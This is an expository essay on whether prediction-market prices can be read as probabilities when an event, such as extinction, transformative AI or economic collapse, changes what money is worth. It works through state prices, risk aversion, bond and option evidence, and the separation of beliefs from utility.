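# Markets on events that change the value of money, from extinction to transformative AI

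## What event contracts are and when their prices read as probabilities

An event contract is a financial contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People trade these contracts on exchanges called prediction markets, and the events include elections, inflation figures, football games and the weather. The University of Iowa has run a small market of this kind since 1988, best known for its contracts on American presidential candidates. The business stayed tiny for a long time. Exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the agency's notice *Prediction Markets* (2026). By April 2026 the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, had passed $150 billion in lifetime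 trading, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026).

Traders, journalists and many researchers read the price of such a contract as a probability. This does little harm for an election, but it can be badly misleading when the event changes what a dollar is worth to the person who receives it, as human extinction, an economic collapse or a sudden surge in wealth from AI would.

### An election contract at 60 cents

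In an example from Polymarket Guide's *Introduction to Polymarket*, a trader who thinks Donald Trump will win the 2024 US presidential election buys 100 YES shares at 60 cents each, for $60. If Trump wins, she redeems them for $100. If he loses, they are worth nothing. Somebody else holds the matching NO shares, which pay a dollar each if Trump loses. One YES and one NO together always pay a dollar, so when YES costs 60 cents, NO costs about 40.

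The argument for reading a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance rests on traders' self-interest. Suppose a man puts Trump's chances at 70 percent. A YES share is worth 70 cents to him on average, so at 60 cents he has a reason to buy, and his buying pushes the price up. A woman who puts the chances at 50 percent has a reason to buy NO at 40 cents, which pushes the price of YES down. The price settles where the two pressures balance, somewhere in the middle of the traders' beliefs. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives a version of this argument, and its *How are prices calculated?* uses the same numbers in an example where two people who both believe the chance is 60 percent trade YES at 60 cents and NO at 40. Polymarket titles a section of its documentation "Prices Are Probabilities".

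A contract ends with settlement, when the exchange declares the outcome and pays the holders. On Polymarket, someone usually proposes the outcome and posts a bond, other users have a period in which to dispute it, and the winning shares then become redeemable. The broker Robinhood settles contracts in cash at $1 or $0, according to its *How event contracts work*. Settlement assumes that the exchange still works and the holder is still alive, which traders can take for granted in an election market.

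For ordinary events the reading holds up fairly well. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025 and checked how often the buyers won. The higher the price, the more often they did, and the share of winners ran roughly level with the price. Cheap contracts were the weak spot. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money, because long shots came in less often than their prices implied. (That alone calls for caution with drastic events, whose contracts are often cheap.)

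The sample is also narrower than its size suggests. Its prices come from the last ten days before each market closed. It includes only contracts whose outcomes someone declared, so no sample of this kind, however large, could include human extinction.

### What the reading takes for granted

The marginal utility of money is how much one extra dollar is worth to a particular person. An extra $100 helps someone who is a month behind on rent much more than it helps someone with ten million dollars. Likewise, an extra dollar is worth more to the same person in a future where she is poor than in one where she is rich.

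Reading 60 cents as 60 percent takes four things for granted:

- The winner can collect.
- A dollar is worth the same to the trader whichever way the event goes.
- The wait until settlement costs nothing.
- The stake is small next to what the trader owns, so that the bet itself doesn't make her noticeably richer or poorer.

The size of the stake matters because money has diminishing marginal utility. A woman with $1,000 who spends $600 of it on YES at 60 cents ends up with either $1,400 or $400, and a dollar is worth more to her if she has $400. She will therefore stop buying while the price is still below her estimate of the probability. In practice, the assumption that stakes are small is the safest of the four, because the median transaction that Bürgi and colleagues observed was $35.

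*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists other conditions for reading prices as probabilities: risk neutrality (traders care only about the average payoff, not the risk), shared starting beliefs, competitive trading, no fees, and enough liquidity (enough buyers and sellers at any moment). Fees and thin trading distort the prices of contracts on football games as readily as those on wars.

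Even for ordinary events, economists have disagreed about how closely a contract's price tracks traders' average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that researchers had given no formal justification for the usual reading of prices as probabilities. In his model, each trader has a fixed budget and bets all of it on whichever side looks better. The price then equals the share of traders whose estimate is above it, and it only loosely constrains the average estimate. He gives the example of a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in October 2002. Under Manski's assumptions, the average estimate could have been anywhere from about 56 to about 94 percent.

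Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that this was a worst case. In their baseline model, each extra dollar matters less to a trader the more she already has, so she bets a little when the price is near her own estimate and more when it is further away. The price then equals the traders' average estimate. If richer traders hold different views from poorer ones, it equals an average that gives the rich more weight. When they varied how cautious the traders were, the price usually stayed close to the average estimate.

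They also applied the idea to the 2004 election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election was priced at 55 cents, and polls showed that 62 percent of people thought he was more likely to win. The average estimate of his chances consistent with both figures was between 54 and 59 percent, depending on the model.

For elections, Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to have the stronger argument. But their result assumes that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the bet. Manski's traders simply maximize the number of dollars they expect to win, regardless of which future those dollars arrive in. So both sides leave out the effect that extinction or sudden riches would have on the value of money.

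### Extinction, abundance, collapse and a long wait

Joshua Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* lists some futures in which a bet becomes hard to settle: human extinction, an extreme utopia or dystopia, or a world in which technology has copied or merged the bettors' minds. In such futures, he wrote, the bettors and the currency "may be missing or altered beyond recognition."

Extinction is the clearest case of an event whose contract price can't be read as a probability. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if humanity is extinct by 2040, and a trader thinks this is 20 percent likely. If she plans to hold the contract until settlement, she has no reason to pay anything for YES, because if she wins, there will be no exchange to pay her and she won't be alive to use the dollar. The price would therefore be near zero almost regardless of what people believed. Prices can also be distorted for contracts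 on other events that make extinction more or less likely, since extinction would cancel the bet. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a worked example.

Now suppose that AI might make everybody several times richer within a few years, and that a contract pays a dollar if this happens by 2035. A trader thinks the chance is 50%, and an extra dollar would be worth half as much to her if it happens as if it doesn't. At a price of 50 cents, she would risk 50 cents at full value to win 50 cents at half value, which is a poor deal. She breaks even at about 33 cents, where a 67-cent gain at half value offsets a 33-cent loss at full value. Reading that price as a probability would give about 33%, although she believes the chance is 50%.

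An economic collapse can push the price the other way, above what the trader believes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment passes 20 percent, and she would probably lose her own job in that case. If an extra dollar would matter twice as much to her then, she will pay up to about 67 cents for the contract even if she thinks the odds are even (own calculation). She is buying insurance, a motive that Wolfers and Zitzewitz excluded from their model and that Kalshi mentions to its customers as a reason to buy. But if the collapse also makes the currency worthless, the contract is worth about as little to her as the one on extinction. In finance, a price that mixes belief with the value of money in this way is called a risk-neutral probability, and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) classes event contract prices as such.

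A distant settlement date can push a contract's price below the event's probability. If a contract settles in ten years, the buyer's money is usually locked up until then. In a safe bond at 4 percent a year, 68 cents would grow to a dollar in that time. Even a trader certain of winning therefore has no reason to pay more than 68 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, unless the exchange pays interest on her stake. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) uses the phrase "discounted probabilities" for prices that reflect this and some other costs of delayed payment. Older evidence is consistent with this. Bürgi and colleagues recount that Page and Clemen, who studied the exchange InTrade in 2013, found prices too high for long shots and too low for favorites when settlement was far off, and no significant error shortly before closing.

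Part of that 4 percent only makes up for rising prices. The real interest rate is what remains after subtracting inflation. Someone who earns 5 percent in a year when prices rise by 3 percent can buy about 2 percent more at the end of it, so the real rate is about 2 percent. Real rates affect the cost of a long bet, but in principle they could also rise if people expected to be far richer soon, or dead, because those people would have less reason to save. This could happen without anybody trading an event contract.

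### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its internal design or test scores. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability rather than its effect, and roughly means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Writers use both terms loosely, especially AGI, which can mean matching a typical person or matching the best experts. A contract may settle on something else, such as a test result or a company's announcement.

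Fox's own bet with the economist Robin Hanson shows how far a definition can stray from the everyday sense. They bet on whether the first AGI to dominate humans would derive from emulations of human brains. They set the date as the moment when machines of at least human-level general intelligence control more computing power than ordinary humans do. By that test, the bet might stay open for years after a laboratory built a machine that matched every professional in the world.

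The difference affects prices. A company could announce AGI without any immediate change in wages or interest rates. If traders expected that, a contract that settles on the announcement would behave much like an election contract. The event in Fox and Hanson's bet, by contrast, would very likely change the value of money. A system too narrow to count as AGI under any definition might still transform the economy. Two contracts with "AGI" in the title, both at 30 cents, can therefore need quite different corrections, depending on their settlement rules.

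Anyone who wants a probability for such an event has to start with existing prices on prediction markets and in bonds and shares, and work out how large a correction each price needs and whether any correction can recover what people believe. Writing better contracts comes next, because the corrections that fail show which contract term causes the trouble. People have already tried such contracts on a small scale. Fox and Hanson agreed that the loser would pay whatever $3,000 in a stock-index fund had grown to by the time the bet was settled, instead of a fixed sum. The economist Bryan Caplan's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the end of the world, whose terms Econlib (2017) published, paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start so that he could spend it before any end of the world.

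## Converting a price into a probability when wealth differs between outcomes

The last section found the break-even prices of 33 and 67 cents by comparing a dollar's value to a trader if an event happens with its value to her if it doesn't. Economists usually derive such prices in more steps, comparing the value of a dollar in each outcome with the value of a dollar today. The longer method is useful because it leads to a rule that also applies to bonds and options.

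### The price of a dollar in one outcome

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a recession next year, and someone offers her a contract that pays one dollar if it comes. Each dollar she spends on the contract has a certain value to her now. In return she gets a 10 percent chance of a dollar during a recession, when she will be short of money and will value it more, though she marks it down a little because she has to wait. She keeps buying until the two sides balance:

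price × value of a dollar today = probability × patience × value of a dollar in the recession

Dividing both sides by the value of a dollar today gives:

price = probability × (patience × value of a dollar in the recession ÷ value of a dollar today)

The price on the left is a state price, which is what people pay today for one dollar delivered only in one outcome. The part in brackets is the stochastic discount factor, the weight she uses to convert a future payoff into today's price. "Stochastic" just means that the weight differs between outcomes.

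Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trader gives a recession next year a 10 percent chance. Her weight on a dollar is 0.88 in an ordinary year and 1.76 in a recession, when an extra dollar matters twice as much to her. The state price of a dollar in the recession is then 0.10 × 1.76, or 17.6 cents, and the state price of a dollar in the ordinary year is 0.90 × 0.88, or 79.2 cents. Anyone who buys both is certain to have a dollar next year, so a safe bond that pays a dollar must cost 96.8 cents, which implies an interest rate of about 3.3 percent. Dividing each state price by 96.8 cents gives the risk-neutral probabilities, 18.2 percent for the recession and 81.8 percent for the ordinary year. A trader who cared only about average payoffs would have to put the chance of a recession at 18.2 percent, rather than 10 percent, to find these prices fair.

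The same logic covers assets that pay in many outcomes. As Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set it out, the price of any asset is the average of its future payoff multiplied by the stochastic discount factor, provided that nobody can make money without risk. If people can buy a dollar in every outcome separately, only one such factor fits the prices. Otherwise several may fit equally well. (The factor can even be zero, as it would be after human extinction, and that case needs separate treatment.)

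On an exchange where YES and NO together cost a dollar, prices are roughly risk-neutral probabilities, apart from the interest traders lose while waiting for the payout. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) read Kalshi's prices this way in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, but warn that these probabilities may differ from real-world ones because of risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk.

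### Market odds and believed odds

Dividing the recession's state price by the ordinary year's makes patience and the value of a dollar today cancel out. What remains is a short rule:

q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p)

Here q is the market price as a fraction of a dollar, p is the probability the trader believes, and k is the marginal utility of money if the event happens divided by its marginal utility if it doesn't. So market odds equal believed odds times k. In the example, believed odds of 1 to 9 and a k of 2 give market odds of 2 to 9, which is the same 18.2 percent as before. The prices of 33 and 67 cents in the last section follow from the same rule, with k equal to one half and 2 respectively.

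Solving for the belief gives:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

When k is 1, the price equals the probability. For a cheap contract, the probability is close to q divided by k, so a small percentage error in k causes a nearly equal percentage error in the probability. The effect is smaller for contracts priced near the middle of the range and very small for those priced close to a dollar.

Calculating k requires an estimate of how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar drops when a person's consumption (what she spends on living) rises by one percent. If her consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her at a relative risk aversion of 1, a quarter as much at 2, and a sixteenth as much at 4. If the event multiplies traders' consumption by x and relative risk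 aversion is g, then k = 1 / x^g.

A value of 2 is common. Andrews and Farboodi use it, and so does the benchmark in *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026), which tries to extract crash probabilities from option prices. All the table's figures are calculated by applying the rule to two events, one that makes traders ten times richer and one that halves their consumption.

| Relative risk aversion | k if traders are ten times richer | Price of an event they believe is 50% likely | k if consumption halves | Price of an event they believe is 10% likely |
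|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 cents | 2 | 18 cents |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 cent | 4 | 31 cents |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 cent | 16 | 64 cents |

Someone who sees only the price has to use the table in reverse to infer the belief, and the result depends heavily on risk aversion. If an event would raise consumption tenfold, a price of 1 cent implies a belief of about 9 percent when relative risk aversion is 1, about 50 percent when it is 2 and about 99 percent when it is 4. If an event would halve consumption, a price of 31 cents implies about 18, 10 or 3 percent at the same three levels of risk aversion. The range is narrower for the bad event because a fall by half is a much smaller change than a tenfold rise.

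Exchanges also limit which prices traders can quote. In the contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's traders can quote only whole cents from 1 to 99. With a relative risk aversion of 2, any belief between about 33 and 60 percent in the tenfold event would round to the same 1 cent (own calculation). With a relative risk aversion of 4, the right price is about a hundredth of the lowest quote.

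A real event can lead to many possible worlds, so k has to average the value of money over all of them, and poor worlds dominate that average. Suppose the event, if it happens, has a 90 percent chance of raising traders' consumption tenfold and a 10 percent chance of halving it. With a relative risk aversion of 2, k is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4, or about 0.41. If traders believe the event is 50 percent likely, it trades at 29 cents, compared with 1 cent without the bad outcome (own calculation). A small chance of a bad version of the event can therefore move the price more than beliefs about the good version.

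The rule treats the market as a single trader, but real traders disagree. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that the price equals the average estimate in a model where relative risk aversion is 1. He and Treich (2017) proved in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that no other kind of utility guarantees this result. For example, if two equally rich traders put an event at 5 and 35 percent, both have a relative risk aversion of 4, and the event does not affect their other wealth, the contract trades at about 16 cents, while their average estimate is 20 percent (own calculation). This gap is small next to those in the table, but it shows that a price can differ from the average belief even when k is 1.

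### Company defaults and hurricanes

Corporate bonds let us measure the gap between price and probability, because rating agencies have decades of records on which companies defaulted on their debts. Companies pay more interest than the government, partly because they might default. From the extra interest, we can calculate the probability of default at which the bond would be fairly priced for an investor who cares only about the average return. We can then compare that probability with how often such companies defaulted.

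Hull, Predescu and White made that comparison in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*. For a seven-year bond rated A (a fairly safe grade), they found that the default probability implied by the price was almost ten times the historical one. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, when investors have already lost money elsewhere, so we would expect k to be above 1.

A k of 10 is too high, though. With a relative risk aversion of 2, investors' consumption would have to be about 68 percent lower when the company defaults than when it doesn't (own calculation), a fall far worse than the Great Depression's, so the price must also reflect other factors. Corporate bonds are harder to sell quickly than government bonds, and American states tax the interest on them. The historical record can also understate the danger if investors fear a wave of defaults that hasn't happened yet.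 The tenfold gap is real, but most of it probably doesn't reflect differences in the value of money.

Catastrophe bonds make a cleaner test. An insurer sells such a bond to investors, who earn a high interest rate but lose some or all of their money if, say, a hurricane of a certain strength hits Florida. Specialist firms estimate the expected loss from models of the weather and the insured buildings, so the probability doesn't come from the market. A hurricane also leaves most investors about as rich as they were. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re points to the bonds' "non-correlation with the broader market". One might therefore expect k to be close to 1, with investors charging roughly the expected loss.

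Catastrophe bond investors charge more than twice the expected loss. At the end of December 2025 the market paid a spread (the interest above the safe rate) of 5.17 percent a year against an expected loss of 2.33 percent, according to the trade publication Artemis. Insurance Insider's *bond sponsors adding soft market features while spreads hold up* (2026) reports that the consultancy Lane Financial put average yields at 5.98 percent on 31 March 2026, with an expected loss of 2.45 percent. Reading the December spread as the probability of losing everything would give about 5 percent, while the modelled figure was near 2 percent.

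The premium also changes a lot for reasons unrelated to the weather. Insurance Journal reports that it fell from roughly 11 percent in early 2023 to about 5.2 percent in February 2026, and that a lack of major losses had allowed issuers to offer less. Changes in the riskiness of new bonds can't explain the whole decline. Artemis reports that Lane Financial's multiples, which compare spreads at constant expected losses, were at or below their lowest level in the past 25 years in 2026. Multiples also differ between bonds at any given time. Bodoff and Gan (2021) note that the industry quotes spreads as a multiple of expected loss, and that this multiple has to vary considerably with the size of the loss to fit the data.

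The most likely explanation is that the people who buy catastrophe bonds differ from the general public. A fund that holds little else does become poorer when a hurricane hits, and its managers set the price. When the odds rule is applied to a market price, k therefore depends on who is trading. A contract on an AI boom would have a different k if it were held mostly by employees of AI companies than if it were held by the people they might put out of work.

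### Kalshi and Polymarket

For most event contracts k should be close to 1, because the event barely changes anyone's wealth. One example is whether a company's quarterly earnings beat analysts' forecasts. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which prices of contracts on this event represent subjective probabilities. If prices on such events differ from how often the events happen, the cause is probably something other than a difference in the value of money between outcomes.

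The prices do differ. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, compared prices with outcomes for 290,730 contracts from six platforms. His formula moves each probability along a bell curve by a fixed distance, lambda, and he estimates how large the distance must be to turn the true probabilities into the observed prices. A lambda of zero would mean that prices match outcomes. He finds 0.187 on Kalshi and 0.164 on Polymarket. With a lambda of 0.18, an event with a true probability of 10 percent trades at about 13.5 cents, and in the odds rule that corresponds to a k of about 1.4 (own calculation). Going the other way, his formula turns a price of 10 cents into about 7 percent. (Yang's page gives 8.4 percent, which doesn't fit the formula.)

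Yang calls lambda a pricing wedge. Part of it may be a risk premium, but his estimates suggest that much of it isn't. Forecasters on Metaculus, Good Judgment and INFER compete for reputation and stake no money, so they can't be charging for financial risk. Yet lambda is between 0.287 and 0.635 on those platforms, which is higher than on Kalshi. On Manifold, which uses play money, lambda is negative. Yang concedes that the platforms differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of real stakes.

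His formula also pushes every price in the same direction, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found that long shots were overpriced and contracts above 50 cents slightly underpriced. They could reproduce that pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Yang's wedge also disappears in markets with more than $10,000 of trading, but Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in every volume quintile of their sample. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement.

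Kalshi's economic contracts come closer to a test of k, because recessions and inflation do affect how much money people have. Diercks and colleagues compared actual inflation, unemployment and interest rates with the probabilities that Kalshi prices implied 28 days before each announcement and on the day. If the prices were real-world probabilities, each tenth of the market's distribution should contain the actual figure about a tenth of the time. The results came close to that, except that low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than the prices implied. The market had therefore overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment, as the rule predicts when a dollar is worth more in bad times. The effect is slight over these horizons of a month or less, and Diercks and colleagues do not estimate its size.

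Diercks and colleagues also found that two markets implied different odds for the same interest rates. In 2025, prices of options on a benchmark overnight lending rate implied that the most likely outcome for the fourth quarter was no rate cut, while Kalshi's prices favored a cut. Part of the difference came from a small gap between the benchmark and the Federal Reserve's own rate. Diercks and colleagues suggest that another part came from large institutions, which may have been buying options to protect themselves against rates staying high. If so, the option prices reflected more demand for insurance, and Kalshi's prices were closer to what its traders believed, because they were small traders with less to insure.

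*Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compares Polymarket's contracts on whether bitcoin will pass a certain price with the risk-neutral probabilities implied by Binance's bitcoin options. Both prices refer to nearly the same event, so any difference in the value of money between outcomes that both groups of traders share should cancel out. Polymarket's prices were still higher than the options implied, especially for unlikely outcomes, and a gap took about four hours to shrink by half. Polymarket's traders may overpay for long shots, or few people may move money between the two platforms to profit from the difference. Neither price measures the actual probability that bitcoin would pass the threshold.

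A gap between prices and outcomes may also not fit the pattern expected of a risk premium. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and finds that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50 cents, while prices in short-term weather markets are too far from it. A difference in the value of money between outcomes would push a contract's price up or down depending on whether the event is good or bad for traders. There is no obvious reason why it would pull the prices of both likely and unlikely political outcomes toward 50 cents.

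Studies of ordinary contracts are therefore of little use for estimating k for a drastic event. Under Yang's estimate for Kalshi, a contract on an event with a 50 percent chance would trade at about 57 cents. If the event made traders ten times richer, the contract would trade at about 1 cent.

### Option prices and the recovery theorem

Traders can use options to build YES contracts on stock market levels for which exchanges don't list one. A call option with a strike of 100 pays the amount by which an index exceeds 100 on a set date, and nothing if it ends lower. The economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 how to calculate state prices from the prices of a set of calls.

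Suppose an index can end only on multiples of ten, and calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost $13, $6.50 and $2.50. Buying the 90 call and selling the 100 call costs $6.50 and pays $10 if the index ends at 100 or higher, so a dollar in those outcomes costs 65 cents. The same calculation with the 100 and 110 calls gives a cost of 40 cents for a dollar if the index ends at 110 or higher. The difference, 25 cents, is the state price of the index ending at exactly 100. With strikes close enough together, this method gives the whole distribution, and the state price at each level is the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike. Diercks and colleagues need only the second subtraction, because the Kalshi contracts they use already pay a fixed dollar. On one day in July 2025, a contract on the Federal Reserve's rate being above 4 percent in December traded at 40 cents and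 one on its being above 4.25 percent at 22 cents, which leaves 18 cents for the range in between.

Options give only risk-neutral probabilities, so converting them to real-world probabilities still requires a k for each outcome. *The Physical Crash Frontier* models an investor whose whole wealth is in the stock market and whose relative risk aversion is 2. The conversion then multiplies each outcome's risk-neutral probability by the square of the market's payoff in that outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. If the risk-neutral probability is 10 percent that the market halves and 90 percent that it rises about 6 percent, the real-world probability that it halves is about 2.4 percent (own calculation).

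But options trade at only a limited number of strikes, and nobody knows what lies beyond the highest. *The Physical Crash Frontier* finds that, under certain conditions and with relative risk aversion above 1, a finite set of option quotes can't by itself rule out a real-world crash probability arbitrarily close to zero. As an absurd example, adding a one-in-a-million risk-neutral chance that the market ends at a thousand times its present level raises the price of any ordinary call by about 0.1 percent of the index, which could pass for noise. But with a risk aversion of 2, that outcome's weight is multiplied by a thousand squared, or a million, so its real-world probability comes out at about 49 percent and the chance of a crash falls by about half (own calculation). The 1-cent contract in the table has the same problem, in a much smaller market.

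All of these conversions require an assumption about risk aversion, which the financial economist Stephen Ross claimed was unnecessary. His recovery theorem, published in 2015, starts from a list of conditions the economy can be in, such as normal times and slump, and a table of state prices for moving from each condition to each condition a year later. One can derive the table, including the prices that would hold if the economy were in a condition other than today's, from the prices of options with different expiry dates. Ross then assumed that the stochastic discount factor between any two conditions equals a constant that reflects patience, times the value of a dollar in the later condition, divided by its value in the earlier one.

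Suppose that in normal times, a dollar paid next year only if times stay normal costs 86.4 cents, and one paid only if there is a slump costs 12 cents. In a slump, a dollar paid only if times return to normal costs 38.4 cents, and one paid only if the slump continues costs 48 cents. The real-world probabilities from each starting condition must sum to one, which gives two equations in two unknowns, patience and how much more a dollar is worth in a slump. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one solution makes every value of a dollar positive. In that solution, patience is 0.96 and a dollar is worth 1.25 times as much in a slump as in normal times. This gives a 10 percent chance of a slump after a normal year, against a risk-neutral 12.2 percent (own calculation), without assuming a level of risk aversion or using historical data.

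Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman objected in 2016 that Ross's assumption rules out permanent shocks to people's wealth, which most economic models contain. In Ross's setup the value of a dollar depends only on the current condition of the economy, so when the economy returns to normal, the value of a dollar does too. If a bad year leaves everyone permanently poorer, the discount factor has an additional part that Ross's method leaves out. The method still produces a single set of positive probabilities, but according to Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, these generally mix people's beliefs with their attitude to long-run risk.

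The method makes no correction in the simplest such case, where income grows quickly or slowly each year at random, each change is permanent, and growth in one year is independent of growth in the next. State prices are then the same after a fast year as after a slow one, so both rows of Ross's table are identical. The only solution gives a dollar the same value in fast and slow years, and the "recovered" probabilities are the risk-neutral ones (own calculation). A jump that made everybody ten times richer for good would be a permanent change of this kind. If traders gave it a 50 percent chance and had a relative risk aversion of 2, the method applied to this economy would convert the 1-cent price into a probability of about 1 percent.

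## Checking whether belief can be separated from the value of money

Every conversion so far has needed a source other than the price for k, the ratio of a dollar's value if the event happens to its value if it doesn't. Better methods can't remove that need, because we can't separate a person's beliefs from what money is worth to her using only her bets, however many she makes.

### Two traders at one price

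A nurse and a builder both trade a contract that pays a dollar if there is a recession next year. The nurse thinks a recession is 50 percent likely. Her job is safe, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not there is a recession. The builder thinks a recession is only 20 percent likely, but he would probably lose his job in one, and a dollar would then be worth four times as much to him. Both break even at 50 cents. For the builder, a dollar in a recession counts for 0.2 × 4 and a dollar otherwise counts for 0.8 × 1, which are equal. If both buy at 45 cents, someone who sees only their trades can't tell that the builder thinks a recession is unlikely.

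Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well. Here the odds rule has one known number, the price, and two unknown ones, belief and k. Larger stakes don't help if winnings lose value at the same rate in both outcomes. One can multiply the probability of each outcome by some positive number, divide the value of money in that outcome by the same number, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and still predict exactly the same bets. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, concludes that we can safely infer only that if someone cares which way a bet on an event pays, she thinks the event has some chance of happening.

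*Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau 1995) shows that small money bets reveal the product of the bettor's probabilities and marginal utility of money, and that this product is enough to work out the bettor's own best decision. The builder can therefore decide how much insurance to buy without separating the two, but an outsider who wants to know his opinion of the economy has to separate them.

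### Savage's assumption and the sick wife

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have found a way to separate belief from the value of money. In his theory, a person chooses between acts, each of which gives her a prize in each possible state of the world. If her choices satisfy a list of postulates, they fit a single probability for every event and a single scale of value for prizes. One postulate requires that her ranking of prizes stay the same in every state that matters to her. Another requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on.

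A person's choices determine a unique probability only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. Savage's postulates guarantee that a scale of value with this property fits the choices, but other scales fit them too, each with its own probabilities. The economist Edi Karni objects in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this assumption makes the theory much less general.

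Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987. In his example, a man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as a fair coin is to land heads. He may still prefer a $100 bet on the operation to one on the coin, because the bet on the coin could pay him when his wife is dead and $100 means little to him.

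Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of money depends on which event occurs as well as on how much money the person has. The builder values a dollar more in a recession because he would be poor. But the widower may be as rich as before, so an estimate of k based on his wealth and relative risk aversion would miss the change in how much he values a dollar.

Savage replied that "$100" was a bad description of the prize. The man wins either "$100 and my wife is alive" or "$100 and my wife is dead", and these are different prizes. That removes the contradiction, but Savage's theory needs every prize to be available in every state. As Baccelli points out, the man would have to rank bets that pay "$50 and the operation succeeded" when the operation has failed. The new description also leaves no way to say that money is worth more in one state than in another, which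 insurance economists routinely assume.

In Baccelli's version, the husband is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances of survival. Baccelli considers four ways he might react to her death. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him in all four cases.

| Husband's reaction if she dies | Value of x dollars to him then | His belief that she will die | What Savage's method infers |
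|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more cautious with money | √x | 50% | No consistent ranking of events |
| Gives up worldly goods | −x | 33% | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Stops caring about anything | The same for any x | 50% | 0% |
| Enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 50% | 33% (own calculation) |

An observer could detect the cautious husband by offering him the same two bets with different prizes. He thinks his wife is 50 percent likely to die. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on a 10 percent event that can only occur if she lives than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. The prize doesn't change his beliefs, so the observer would know that something else was affecting his choices. The husband who gives up worldly goods is also easy to detect, since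 he would pay to avoid winning.

The other husbands satisfy every postulate, and their bets look normal. Baccelli gives an election version of the man who stops caring. A foreigner consults a local expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win. She is also so convinced that his victory would ruin the country that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She won't bet on him at any price, so the foreigner concludes that he has no chance.

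### Dollars, yen and scoring rules

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the choice of prize alone can change the probabilities inferred from a trader's choices. In their example, a dollar may be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and a trader finds a dollar paid only if one rate occurs as attractive as a dollar paid only if another does. If dollars are worth the same to her at every rate, she must think that each rate has a one-third chance.

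Someone now offers her the same bets in yen. A yen buys a whole cent at the first rate and only two-thirds of a cent at the last, so she would rather be paid in yen at the first rate. If we assume instead that a *yen* is worth the same to her at every rate, we get probabilities of about 41, 32 and 27 percent, though she hasn't changed her mind. Each set of probabilities is the only one that fits its assumption, and we can't tell from her bets in either currency which assumption is right.

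This also affects other ways of getting people to reveal a probability. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler compared three of them in a 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted:

- A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the expert names the price at which she would trade it. An event contract is a note of this kind.
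- A scoring rule pays her according to how close her stated probability comes to the outcome. Under a common version, she loses an amount proportional to the square of her error.
- In the lottery method, she chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a wheel of fortune comes up, and the questioner adjusts the wheel until she has no preference.

If an extra dollar is worth the same to the expert however rich she is, all three methods give her true probability. If it isn't, the lottery method still works as long as she has no other stake in the event. The scoring rule and the note work only if she has no other stake and the payments are very small. When her fortune depends on the event and the value of a dollar depends on her fortune, all three can give the wrong probability.

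The builder's example shows that the choice of method matters little. A small prize paid in a recession is worth 0.8 per dollar to him. The same prize from a wheel that wins with chance w is worth w × (0.8 + 0.8), because he could win it whether or not there is a recession, so he values the two prizes equally when w is 50 percent. A small squared-error penalty also costs him least, on average, if he reports 50 percent. He believes the chance of a recession is 20 percent, but all three methods give 50 percent, matching the 50 cents at which he would trade the contract (own calculation).

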